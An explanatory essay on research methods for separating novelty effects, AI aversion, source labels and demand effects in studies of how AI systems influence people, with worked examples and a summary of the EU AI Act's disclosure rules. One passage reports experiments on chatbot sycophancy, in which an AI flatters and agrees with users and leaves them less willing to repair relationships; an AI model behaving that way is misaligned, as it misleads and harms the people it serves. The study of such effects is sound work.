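# Separating Novelty Effects from Lasting Influence in Studies of AI's Impact on People

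## How newness and AI aversion distort measured influence

Research on AI's influence asks how contact with AI systems changes what people believe, what they like, how they feel and whom they confide in. In most of this research, experimenters have people talk to a chatbot, read a machine-written story or use an AI companion, then compare their answers with those of people who did something else. But people respond to AI partly because it is new to them, and partly because they know or suspect that it is AI. Either reaction can make a passing response look like lasting influence, or hide real influence.

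Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used the usual set-up in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They paid UK adults to talk for about seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to win support for one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Afterwards, each person rated their support on a seven-point scale and could sign the petition with their name and email address. A second group talked with an AI about something neutral. In the later of the two experiments, people in the persuasion group were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than those in the second group, and their support rose by 0.15 standard deviations more.

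A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. A rise from 10% to 29.7% is 19.7 points, though it nearly triples the number of signers. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around their average. If the answers follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.15 standard deviations moves the middle person from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Randomisation means that chance alone decides who goes into which group, so the groups start out alike on average. As EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains, researchers can then read later differences as effects of the conditions plus random noise.

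That reasoning has a limit. It shows that something about the persuasive conversation moved people, and leaves open which part of it did.

### What one measured change can contain

Suppose a participant chats once and then reports a changed view, or a better mood. The change may contain at least five things:

- What the chatbot wrote: its facts, its arguments, its sympathy. The content effect is the difference made by what the AI or human actually produced, with beliefs about the source held fixed.
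- Interest in a new thing. A novelty effect is a temporary change in response that occurs because something is new to the person.
- Dislike of the source. AI aversion is a less favourable response to something because the person believes that it comes from AI.
- Expectations of AI. Someone who thinks of AI as brilliant may find an ordinary answer impressive.
- The wish to please the researchers, by giving the answer they seem to want. Economists call the resulting distortions demand effects.

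Aversion and expectations both act through what people believe about the source. They both contribute to the label effect, which is the difference made by what people are told about the source when the content stays the same.

Whether novelty and AI aversion distort a study's result depends on its estimand, the precisely stated effect that the researchers set out to estimate. Both are part of the effect if the researchers want to know how a first conversation with an openly labelled chatbot affects people this year, but they are sources of error if the researchers want to know how chatbots will affect people who use them daily.

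How much novelty distorts a result also depends heavily on the comparison condition, which is what participants do or see instead of the AI exposure being tested. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, both groups talked with an AI, so any lift in mood or curiosity that the groups shared cancels out. But if newness makes people attend more closely to arguments, that part of the novelty effect stays in the result, because only one group was given arguments. If the second group had read a leaflet instead, nearly all of the chatbot's novelty effect would have stayed in the result.

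In the simplest case the ingredients add up:

measured effect = content + novelty + expectations + demand − aversion

Take some invented numbers, in standard deviations. Content is worth 0.20, novelty adds 0.10, aversion removes 0.25, and the rest is zero. The study reports 0.05, and a reader concludes that the AI hardly matters. Now hide the source, so that nobody suspects AI and aversion drops to zero. The study reports 0.30, half as much again as the content deserves. A first-contact study can err in either direction, and its result alone does not reveal which. (Real reactions need not add so neatly. Someone who distrusts AI may stop reading, which shrinks the content effect as well.)

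Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results on consumers' responses to AI, from 76,142 people over two decades, and found an average penalty of 0.21 standard deviations. They consider this resistance strongly dependent on context, "rapidly evolving", and often a by-product of how researchers study it. But MIT Sloan describes another meta-analysis, of more than 160 studies, in which people favoured AI when they thought it more capable than a human and the task needed no personal touch. Creative work is one area where researchers have often found a penalty for the AI label.

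Researchers can separate the effect of an AI label from the effect of the content by using a crossed design, which varies the true source and the stated source independently. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, a 2026 paper on how people judge empathy in text, participants read AI-written and human-written passages and believed either kind to come from a person or a machine. Earlier work had found that people prefer AI text until they learn its source. In this study, the AI label did not reduce the advantage of the AI-written passages, while participants found the human-written ones stronger in emotional empathy regardless of the stated author. Researchers therefore cannot correct for AI aversion by subtracting a standard amount taken from the literature.

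Newness can also count against a product. Software users often resist a redesign because the first version they learned has become their standard. Researchers at HSE, a university in Moscow, discuss this habit as "baby duck syndrome". For someone used to a human tutor or an older chatbot, an unfamiliar AI may start at a disadvantage that fades with use.

### Three kinds of change over time

"The novelty will wear off" can mean several different things, and they call for different studies.

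Habituation is the weakening of a response as the same kind of exposure repeats. A person who moves next to a railway line wakes at every train in the first week but sleeps through them by the second month, even though the trains are just as loud.

Persistence is how much of the effect of a single exposure remains at a later date. If someone takes a week-long Spanish course and tries to order dinner in Spanish a year later, the effect that persisted is what they can still say.

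Period change is a shift across a whole population over calendar time. Many shoppers were once nervous about paying by card online, but few are now. Someone who buys online for the first time today has had no chance to habituate, yet is probably calmer than a first-time buyer was in 1998.

The three can change independently. A tenth conversation with a chatbot may shift a person's opinion less than the first (habituation), even if the shift from the first fully persists (persistence). A survey that finds an effect a month after one chat therefore does not estimate the effect of daily chats.

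Novelty can wear off quickly. *Virtual Agent Tutors in Sheltered Workshops* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people's interest in a task had already dropped after the second session with a chatbot, compared with a human partner. The appeal of some AI companions also fades over longer use. One remedy is a run-in period, in which people use the system normally before the treatment starts so that early novelty can fade. But novelty can return. In *The Novelty Effect in Large Display Deployments*, Koch, von Luck and colleagues (2018) studied large screens in everyday settings and saw the effect both at first installation and when an existing system changed. Companies update chatbots often, so a run-in that ends just before a major update may not help much.

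Longer studies also have to contend with attrition, the loss of participants, which biases results when those who leave differ from those who stay. If bored users leave first, average enthusiasm among the remaining users can hold steady even while every individual's enthusiasm declines.

Habituation and period change are easy to confuse, as an older prediction shows. Xiao et al. (2019), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, tested a chatbot that interviewed people for surveys, and expected that its novelty "may wear off as chatbots become a norm". Chatbots becoming a norm is a period change, which can affect even people who have never used one. They expected another part of the chatbot's effect to last, because its ability to acknowledge answers and probe for more would continue to shape what people wrote. Testing that claim about content requires people for whom the chatbot is no longer new.

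### The "old" and "new" experiment

Believing that something is new can sway people even when it isn't. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) gave 48 people four pairs of technologies to compare: computer mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The two versions in each pair worked identically and differed only in cosmetic features, such as colour or font, and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". The researchers balanced the order of the technologies, the order and position of the versions, and which version received which label, so that a preference for a particular colour, for example, could not be mistaken for a preference for newness.

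Up to 77% of participants preferred the version labelled "new". That is about 37 of 48 people, compared with about 24 if the label had no effect. Because 77% is the highest of several figures and the sample was small (a rough 95% interval runs from 63% to 87%), the typical effect was probably weaker. Performance changed less than preference did. Participants made 9.7% fewer misses with the "new" mouse and up to 7.2% fewer errors with the "new" keyboard, while their speed changed less. Enthusiasm for technology, which the researchers measured separately, did not prevent the label from influencing people's judgments.

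Search engines labeled "new" received ratings up to 7.1% higher. For chatbots, people rated the version they preferred up to 11.6% higher than the other. People generally rate what they prefer more highly, so the 11.6% should not be quoted as the gain from calling a chatbot new. The label may have raised chatbot ratings indirectly, by making people more likely to prefer the version labeled new, but this figure does not measure how much.

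The design isolates the effect of believing that something is new. Both versions in a pair worked alike, and each person met both in the same session, so any curiosity or clumsiness that comes with first use affected both equally and cancelled out. Only the label differed systematically. During a first week with an AI companion, people also explore, are surprised, and learn what to ask. Ma and colleagues' experiment gives no estimate of the effect of that experience, and a single session cannot show how long the label's effect lasts.

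People can also favor new things that carry no label. *The Evaluative Advantage of Novel Alternatives* describes one way this can happen. People avoid options that once disappointed them, so they never correct an undeserved bad impression of an old option, while a new option has had no time to collect such impressions. Someone who gave up on a chatbot after one bad answer may therefore overrate the next one they try relative to the first.

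### Expectations and the wish to please

Calling a system "AI" can raise people's expectations much as calling it "new" does, but higher expectations do not always change the outcome. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary office mouse. In one round they believed that predictive AI was steadying the cursor, and in another that AI was adjusting it to their heart rate and perspiration, though neither system existed. On a seven-point scale, expected performance rose from 3.6 for the plain mouse to about 5.6 for each sham version. Throughput, a combined measure of speed and accuracy, barely changed, from 5.54 bits per second for the plain mouse to 5.57 and 5.60 for the shams. Students' ratings of workload and usability after use did not reliably improve either, although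 several described the predictive version in interviews as "smoother" or "faster".

With 28 people, the study could easily have missed a small effect. A non-significant result alone cannot show that an effect is negligible. For that, researchers need an equivalence test, which is a test of whether the effect is smaller than a limit set in advance. Even so, the comparison shows that timing matters, since asking people only before use would have revealed a large AI effect, and asking them only afterwards would have revealed little or no effect.

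Demand effects could explain some of these results. A participant who sees one chatbot labelled "old" and another "new" can guess which one the researchers hope will win, and Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which people favoured whichever of two identical options they thought the researcher had made. The writing experiment in *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) used standard precautions against this: each participant saw only one version, the recruitment notice described a broader purpose, and a closing question asked what participants thought the study was about.

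De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that these effects probably have limited impact. The most direct test is to tell people the hypothesis and see whether their answers change. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, ran this test across five experimental designs with more than 12,000 people, and the treatment effects stayed the same. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) reports a similar result with 2,254 people, who took in the hypothesis but behaved no differently.

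Other studies give more reason to worry about demand effects. De Quidt et al. (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, deliberately signalled to participants what the researchers wanted, to bound how far such signals could shift the results. Across 11 classic tasks, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pools 52 studies that gave participants explicit cues and reports an average shift of 0.21 towards the hypothesis. The range around that average runs from a large shift towards the hypothesis to a moderate shift against it, so some participants evidently resist the cues.

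Whether a bias of that size matters depends on the result. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single open conversation with a chatbot, inside a survey, moved people 0.36 standard deviations against their original opinion. A demand effect of 0.13 would account for about a third of that shift, but for most of the 0.15 rise in petition support that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. It is less likely to explain their participants' signatures, because signing meant going to a separate website, entering a real name and email address, and agreeing to receive the campaign's emails.

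## Choosing which effect to measure

Suppose readers rate a story lower once they learn that a machine wrote it. A software company testing whether its new model writes better than its old one should keep that penalty out of its test. A magazine that plans to print "written by AI" above its stories needs to know how large the penalty is, because it will affect how readers judge every issue.

### Five effects from one formula

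A simple notation helps to keep such questions apart. Write a person's response as

Y(source, belief, exposure)

Y(source, belief, exposure) is the outcome the researchers measure, such as support for a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Source is who or what produced the material, belief is who or what the person thinks produced it, and exposure is how much contact the person has already had with this kind of AI. Y(AI, human, 0) is the response of someone with no previous exposure who reads AI-written text and believes a person wrote it. Y(AI, AI, 50) is the response of someone who has had 50 chatbot conversations and knows the next one is also with a chatbot.

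A person can read a text for the first time only once, so researchers can observe only one of these values per person. They assign people at random to different combinations and compare the group averages. Each effect below is a difference between two averages, where b is any one belief and e is any one level of exposure.

| Effect | Difference | A decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Content effect | Y(AI, b, e) − Y(human, b, e) | A developer judges whether a model's replies are better than those of human staff |
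| Label effect | Y(AI, AI, e) − Y(AI, human, e) | A regulator considers making labels compulsory |
| Effect of disclosed use | Y(AI, AI, e) − Y(human, human, e) | A campaign considers replacing volunteers with an openly labelled chatbot |
| Effect of covert use | Y(AI, human, e) − Y(human, human, e) | A regulator estimates the harm from bots that pose as people |
| Effect on experienced users | Y(AI, AI, high) − Y(human, human, high) | A historian of culture asks what AI did to taste once it was familiar |

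The effects are related. Adding and subtracting Y(AI, human, e) splits the effect of disclosed use into two parts:

Y(AI, AI, e) − Y(human, human, e) = [Y(AI, AI, e) − Y(AI, human, e)] + [Y(AI, human, e) − Y(human, human, e)]

The first bracket is the label effect. The second is the content effect when everyone believes a human is the source, which is also the effect of covert AI use. The effect of disclosed use is therefore the effect of covert use plus the label effect, so disclosure makes the total effect smaller if people dislike AI.

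Researchers could also split the total effect using Y(human, AI, e), the response to human work that people believe came from AI. The total stays the same, but its parts may differ because an AI label can hurt human work more or less than it hurts AI work. A report of a content effect therefore needs to state what people believed about the source. A crossed design includes all four combinations of actual and believed source, so researchers can check whether the two splits agree.

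In the table, the label effect assumes that people believe the label. Real labels work less cleanly, and so does concealment. If a share p of people see through a covert AI, and respond as they would to an open one, the average response is

(1 − p) × Y(AI, human, e) + p × Y(AI, AI, e)

When p is near zero, the use really is covert. When p is near one, leaving off the label changes almost nothing.

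The historian has the hardest effect to measure. Readers in any given decade will have known that some of the work they read was made with AI and not known it of other work, so the historian needs to combine the effects of disclosed and undisclosed AI work, weighted by how often each occurred. Most heavy users also chose to use AI heavily, so they differ from light users in ways that have nothing to do with AI, and comparing them with newcomers does not by itself isolate the effect of exposure.

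### What the AI is compared with

The formulas compare a chatbot with a human, but the alternative to a chatbot is often a web search, a video or nothing. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Ben Tappin (2026) argues that the effect of using a chatbot depends on what would have happened otherwise, which researchers call the counterfactual, as well as on the chatbot. An effect is the difference between two outcomes, so its size is undefined until researchers specify the second outcome. Changing the comparison condition can even turn a harm into a benefit. Tappin, who studies persuasion, doesn't claim to have discovered this, and notes that medical researchers usually test a new drug against the existing treatment because patients would otherwise have received that.

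One of Tappin's examples is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with an AI over eight rounds. The researchers made the AI sycophantic for half of them and non-sycophantic for the other half. On seven-point scales, people in the sycophantic group rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship than people in the non-sycophantic group did.

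Tappin accepts the result but disputes a common reading of it. In one experiment, the researchers instructed the non-sycophantic AI to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people would otherwise have taken their quarrel to such a critic. Many would have gone to a spouse or a friend, who might have flattered them just as much. Cheng and colleagues also reported that AI models endorse people's actions about 50% more than humans do, but the humans in that comparison were advice columnists and people who wrote top-voted replies on Reddit, who are mostly strangers with no friendship to protect.

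The original paper confirms Tappin's point. Participants in the live experiment talked to one of two AIs, and no group talked to a friend or to nobody. The gap of 1.03 points could therefore mean that flattery made people surer of themselves, that criticism made them less sure, or both. The comparison is still a good one for a developer deciding how agreeable to make a chatbot, because both groups talked to an AI and reactions to its novelty and label largely cancel out. However, the developer's realistic alternative is probably milder than a chatbot that condemns its users, so the gain from a modest change would be smaller. Testing whether chatbots make people worse at mending quarrels would require a different comparison, with a group that handled its quarrels without AI.

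Tappin's other main example is Therabot, a chatbot that experts had adapted for mental health treatment. *The Digital Mirror*, a review of generative AI in mental health care, describes a trial that assigned 210 patients to either a month of treatment or a comparison group. Symptoms improved more among Therabot's users. But the comparison group was on a waiting list, as *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* confirms, and Tappin cites research suggesting that waiting lists may make symptoms worse. Knowing that other people are getting a treatment you are waiting for is stressful, so some of Therabot's advantage may have come from harm to the people who waited. The trial also had no group with a human therapist, although the university's press release and later news coverage encouraged the idea that Therabot rivalled one.

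A waiting list can still be the right comparison for people who would otherwise have waited. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) puts the average wait for mental health services at more than three months. In that paper's trial, the measured benefit depended heavily on the comparison. The trial assigned 147 adults to an AI therapy app, ordinary ChatGPT or no intervention, and measured symptoms of depression before and after three weeks. On the main depression questionnaire, the therapy app beat no intervention by 0.47 standard deviations, but its advantage over ChatGPT was practically zero (0.03).

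Both numbers describe the same app over the same three weeks. The larger one includes the effects of everything the app shared with ChatGPT, such as regular time spent putting worries into words, the novelty of the exercise and the expectation of feeling better. The smaller one roughly estimates what the app's therapeutic design added. With 44 people in one group and 60 in the other, a true difference of a few tenths of a standard deviation in either direction would fit the data. The no-intervention group was also somewhat like a waiting list, because its members agreed to avoid chatbots for psychological help during the trial and received the therapy app afterwards.

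Tappin finds the same pattern in research on information and persuasion. In experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, people who used ChatGPT ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who looked nothing up, but did no better than people who searched the web. Chatbots built to persuade have large effects compared with no message and smaller effects compared with written text, while comparisons with video advertisements give mixed results. A campaign should therefore compare a chatbot with whatever it would otherwise send to the same voters. It should also count how many voters each method reaches, because far more people will watch a 30-second advertisement than discuss politics with a chatbot for ten minutes.

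Tappin argues that the correct comparison for measuring the effect of chatbots on society is whatever people would have been doing otherwise. That differs from person to person. Suppose that an evening with a chatbot leaves people 2 points happier than brooding alone, and 2 points less happy than phoning a friend. If 70% of users would have brooded and 30% would have phoned, the average effect is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2, or +0.8. With the same chatbot but the shares reversed, the effect is −0.8.

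Researchers rarely know these shares. Tappin suggests borrowing methods from studies of social media, such as time-use diaries and experiments in which people give up a service for a while. The shares may also change as AI spreads, since a friend someone would have phoned may be busy using a chatbot too.

The European Union's AI Act also has this problem. It bans manipulative AI techniques that lead people to "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" and so cause significant harm. Tappin found no explanation of what "otherwise" means in the Act or its official guidance. It might mean no AI at all, or a different version of the same AI.

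### Whether to hide the source

Researchers have good reason to remove people's beliefs about the source, or at least make them equal across groups. Medical researchers hide who gets the real drug because expecting to recover can itself make people feel better. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* applies that logic to Woebot, a self-help chatbot for mood and anxiety. In a two-week double-blind trial, 160 people used either a version that followed fixed rules or one with generative AI added. Woebot presents itself as non-human, so neither group had reason to think a person was replying. The researchers chose the rule-based version as the comparison to isolate what generative AI added.

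Hiding the source also gives results that should stay useful for longer. If AI aversion fades, an effect that includes the aversion of 2026 will mislead readers in 2030, whereas a content effect can be combined with whatever people believe about AI by then, though it will still go out of date as the models change. Hiding the source also matters for safety, because AI-written propaganda may look harmless in a labelled test, where participants distrust the source, and still persuade readers who don't know an AI wrote it.

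The opposing argument is that people usually know when they are talking to a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent notice before the chat and a banner throughout it. Afterwards, 98–99% of people in every group said they had talked to an AI. In the group without a label, 29.5% remembered seeing one.

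With p at 0.98 or more, the formulas for covert and disclosed use give almost the same result. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the label and by 13.1 with it, and an equivalence test ruled out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. A regulator can conclude that this label would barely reduce the persuasiveness of a chatbot like this one. But hardly anyone in the experiment believed they were talking to a human, so the label could change few people's beliefs, and the result doesn't show that people respond the same way to AI and to humans.

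The notation also doesn't cover some beliefs, such as what people think a chatbot is trying to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave a third group the label telling them they were talking to a chatbot, and also showed them its persuasive purpose and instructions. Support in that group rose by only 6.3 points.

Beliefs also change what people do in a conversation. Kuta and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who thought they were talking to a computer worried less about being judged and were more willing to express sadness. A person who confides more gets different replies, so researchers who vary the belief in a live chat cannot keep the words the same, even if they use the same system. Removing the belief that the listener is a machine may also remove part of the reason the machine helps.

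Each side is right about different material. Researchers have to disguise a chatbot to measure how people respond when they take it for a person, and people seldom make that mistake unless someone deceives them. A letter or an article carries fewer clues about who wrote it, so readers may well take a machine's text for a person's. The choice of effect should rest on how often people see AI material that they believe a human made, and in Europe that now depends partly on the law.

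### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people to tell those people they are dealing with an AI. A provider is an organisation or person that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. The information must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. The duty also covers providers outside the EU if people use their system's output in the EU.

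A provider may leave out the notice if the AI's nature would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit this exception to cases where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they were dealing with an AI. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot on a public website does not. Public awareness that chatbots exist is not enough. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the law.

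Article 50 contains several other duties:

- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that machines can read. The duty does not cover routine editing tools.
- Organisations that use AI to recognise emotions, or to sort people by biometric data, must inform the people concerned.
- Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deep fake must disclose it. For plainly artistic or satirical works, a notice that does not spoil the work is enough.
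- Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

These duties, like the chatbot duty, all have exceptions for uses that the law authorises for fighting crime. Only the marking duty was delayed. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems on the market before 2 August four more months, until 2 December 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

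Public chatbots in the EU therefore normally disclose that they are AI. A study that hides the AI behind a human name may still be worth doing, but it measures what would happen if a provider broke the rules. With written material, however, readers often need not be told. Machine-readable marks do not change what readers believe, because readers cannot see them. Article 50 does not require a visible label on an AI-generated fantasy novel, most advertising copy or a newspaper article that an editor has checked. A customer service worker who reviews and sends an AI's draft does not have to mention the AI either. It is lawful in all these cases to leave readers unaware of the AI, so a study of covert use measures what happens in ordinary life.

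The law may also change how labels work. The European Commission considers one prominent notice enough for most chatbots, but expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as AI companions to which users may grow attached. It also warns of "banner blindness", in which people habituate to a message they see all the time and stop noticing it. A label effect measured on people who have seen few such notices may therefore overstate the effect on people who see them every day.

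Researchers in the EU can still study covert use. The Act excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and the guidelines give the example of testing whether people can tell an AI's speech from a human's. Ethical standards and data protection law continue to apply. Article 50 applies if the same system also serves the public.

### One set of data, two answers

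A city library invites 30,000 lapsed members to renew, dividing them at random into three equal groups. The first group gets a letter written and signed by a librarian, and 20% renew. The second gets a letter written by an AI but signed by the librarian, and 25% renew. The third gets the same AI letter with an added line stating that an AI wrote it, and 18% renew.

The company that supplied the AI wants to know whether its model writes better letters than the librarian. It compares the 25% return rate for AI letters sent without disclosure with the librarian's 20%, and finds that the model does better by 5 percentage points. The library wants to know whether switching to the AI would bring back more members. Because it has promised members to disclose any use of AI, it compares the 18% return rate for disclosed AI letters with the librarian's 20%, and decides to have the librarian continue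 writing them.

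## Varying who made it and what people are told

The library's three letters did not include one written by the librarian but attributed to an AI. The library therefore knows that the line naming an AI as the author lowered the AI letter's result by 7 percentage points, but not whether it would lower the result of a human-written letter as much. A fully crossed design tests all four combinations, so it can measure the effect of that line on both kinds of writing.

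### The arithmetic of four groups

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot writes more persuasive appeals for a new tram line than professional copywriters do. They collect 20 short appeals from each, matched for length and for the facts they use. They need several texts per source because a contest between one AI text and one human text may turn on a single good sentence. Each participant reads one appeal, headed either "written by an AI" or "written by a person", and chance decides both the text and the heading. Support for the tram line, on a scale from 0 to 100, rises by these invented averages:

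| | Called AI | Called human |
|---|---|---|
| AI text | 9 | 11 |
| Human text | 6 | 8 |

The two texts in each column have the same heading, and the AI text scores 3 points higher in both columns (9 − 6 and 11 − 8), so the content effect is 3. Each row shows the same text under both headings, and calling it AI-written lowers its score by 2 points whoever wrote it (9 − 11 and 6 − 8), so the label effect is −2.

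Researchers who label every text truthfully fill only the two cells where AI text is labeled AI and human text is labeled human. The difference between those cells is 9 − 8 = 1, which is the effect of disclosed use. A developer who mistook it for the content effect would underestimate the effect of the chatbot's content by two-thirds.

If the first cell were 7 instead of 9, the AI heading would lower the AI text's score by 4 points but the human text's by only 2. Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. Its size here is −4 − (−2) = −2. The truthful comparison becomes 7 − 8 = −1, so a study with only truthful labels would find the human texts more persuasive. Yet the AI texts still score higher than the human texts under both headings, by 1 point when readers think an AI wrote what they are reading and by 3 when they think a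 person did.

Papers often report only the averages across the table, which in the second example are 2 for content and −3 for the label. These averages always add up to the truthful comparison, with or without an interaction, so their sum doesn't show whether the label has the same effect on both kinds of text. Readers can check this only if the paper reports all four means.

Interactions also take far more people to measure. If individual changes in support have a standard deviation of 20 points and each cell holds 400 people, the standard error (the typical error due to chance) is 1 point for the averaged content effect and 2 points for the interaction. An estimated interaction of −2 points could then easily be noise. Halving the interaction's standard error would take 1,600 people per cell.

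### True, false, missing and late labels

Two of the four cells carry false labels. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), an experiment on financial advice, assigned such labels carefully. It used advice in the style of an AI, an expert or an online community, and gave one random group correct labels, another no labels and a third wrong ones. With three sources, each text had two possible wrong labels. Under one scheme, AI-style advice carried the community label in the first task and the expert label in the second, and a second scheme reversed the order. The researchers therefore did not tie any style to a single false label, or any false label to a single task.

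A simpler option is to compare a true label with no label. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, had 774 German adults read a short answer from ChatGPT to a question about diets, supplements or snacks. About half saw a line below the text stating that ChatGPT had written it. The researchers thought it unethical to credit a text to a source that had not written it. Their design avoids false statements and matches a choice publishers face, but it cannot estimate a content effect because every text came from the same source.

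Researchers can also reveal the source after people have read the text. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), participants rated the likability of a text's fictitious author, then read that AI had generated or edited a stated percentage of the text, and rated the author again. Comparing each person's two ratings removes a lot of noise. However, announcing AI involvement between ratings invites demand effects, and second ratings can drift for other reasons. A group that rates twice with no announcement would measure the drift. Late disclosure also cannot affect how closely people read the text. It suits questions about the effects of learning the source afterward, such as what happens to an author's reputation, better than questions about labels that people see before reading.

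### What unlabelled readers believe

Readers who see no label still have beliefs about the source. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. Adding a notice that ChatGPT had generated the article lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. The researchers didn't ask readers who saw no notice who they thought had written it. Many probably assumed a BBC journalist had, in which case the 0.16 points is the difference between attributing the article to ChatGPT and attributing it to the BBC. If many already suspected AI, it is partly the difference between being told that AI wrote the article and only suspecting it.

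Labels also don't guarantee that people believe what they are told about who wrote a text. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people judge faulty reasoning in online comments, some participants suspected that comments labelled human were written by AI because they seemed too polished. Others thought comments labelled AI were written by humans because they contained typos and emotional language. When asked which sources they preferred, participants ranked comments with no disclosure last, below those labelled AI. Once people expect labels, they may distrust comments without one.

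Studies therefore need a belief check, a question about who participants think made the material. Asking "Did an AI write this?" before the main questions would create the suspicion it was meant to measure, so it is safer to ask every group afterwards, with neutral wording such as "How do you think this text was produced?" A scale from "certainly a person" to "certainly AI" records partial suspicion, and an option for "I hadn't thought about it" keeps people from inventing a belief on the spot.

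The check also has to measure belief rather than memory. König and colleagues asked participants whether the text had mentioned who wrote it. In the labelled group, only 41.5% said yes, and 135 of the 383 people (35%) correctly named AI. In the unlabelled group, 6.9% said yes. By then, participants had rated the text and drafted a WhatsApp message about it to a friend, so some may have noticed the label and forgotten it. Others may have missed the label but recognised ChatGPT's style. People can also remember a label they never saw, as some did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial.

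Asking late also causes a problem, because the answer may depend on how much people liked what they read. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found in *Beauty Is Human* that people more often credit a picture to a human when it is their favourite. A better AI text could make readers surer that a person wrote it, and adjusting the results for that belief would remove part of the content effect. One remedy is to recruit a separate group who only guess the source. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) did this with 169 people before running their main experiment on faces in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*.

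### From the label to the belief

If most people overlook a label, its average effect will be small even when those who notice it react strongly. For a platform deciding whether to add that label, the small average is the relevant number. For a psychologist studying AI aversion, it understates the reaction. Researchers can estimate the effect of the belief itself by dividing:

effect of believing it is AI = label effect ÷ change in the share who believe it is AI

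In the first tram example, the label effect was −2 points. Suppose 80% of readers thought an AI wrote the text when the heading named an AI, and 30% thought so when it named a person. The heading changed the belief of 50% of readers, so the estimated effect of the belief is −2 ÷ 0.5 = −4 points.

Economists and medical researchers use the same division when some people ignore the treatment they were offered. Besides random assignment, it needs these assumptions:

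- The label affects responses only by changing what people believe about the source. If the notice also irritates readers who had already guessed, the division credits their irritation to other people's change of mind.
- Nobody reacts backwards, for instance by taking an AI label as a trick and becoming surer that a person wrote the text.
- The belief check records what people thought when they formed their response.

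Even then, the answer applies only to people whose belief the label changed. In König and colleagues' study, labelled readers rated the text 5.21 for trustworthiness on a seven-point scale, against 5.38 for unlabelled readers. If the label changed the beliefs of only the 35% who named AI, the drop among them was 0.17 ÷ 0.35, or about half a point. The drop was larger if some unlabelled readers had guessed AI anyway, because the label then changed fewer beliefs, and smaller if some labelled readers noticed the label and later forgot it. Dividing also increases the uncertainty by the same factor of nearly three, so it cannot make a weak result stronger. The method fails for a case like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot, which nearly everyone recognised as AI without a label, because the divisor is close to zero.

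Even when labels are assigned at random, comparing labelled people who noticed the label with those who didn't can mislead, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Among König and colleagues' labelled readers, those who knew that AI had written the text were less willing to share it than those who didn't (3.34 against 3.83 on a seven-point scale). But the readers who correctly named AI also tended to have more education and know more about nutrition, and such people may be choosier about what they share.

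### Showing that a label makes little difference

König and colleagues conclude that the source information did not influence ratings, but their figures for trustworthiness don't support so firm a conclusion. Trustworthiness ratings dropped by 0.14 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from a rise of 0.01 to a drop of 0.28, which just misses statistical significance. The drop became significant when the researchers added back 54 people who had said that their own answers should not be used. The two estimates hardly differ, so it would be wrong to treat one analysis as showing no effect and the other as showing an effect.

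An equivalence test is more useful here. Researchers calculate a 90% confidence interval around their estimate and check whether all of it lies between the lower and upper limits they set in advance. The interval is 90% because the test combines two tests, one for each limit, and each has a 5% risk of error.

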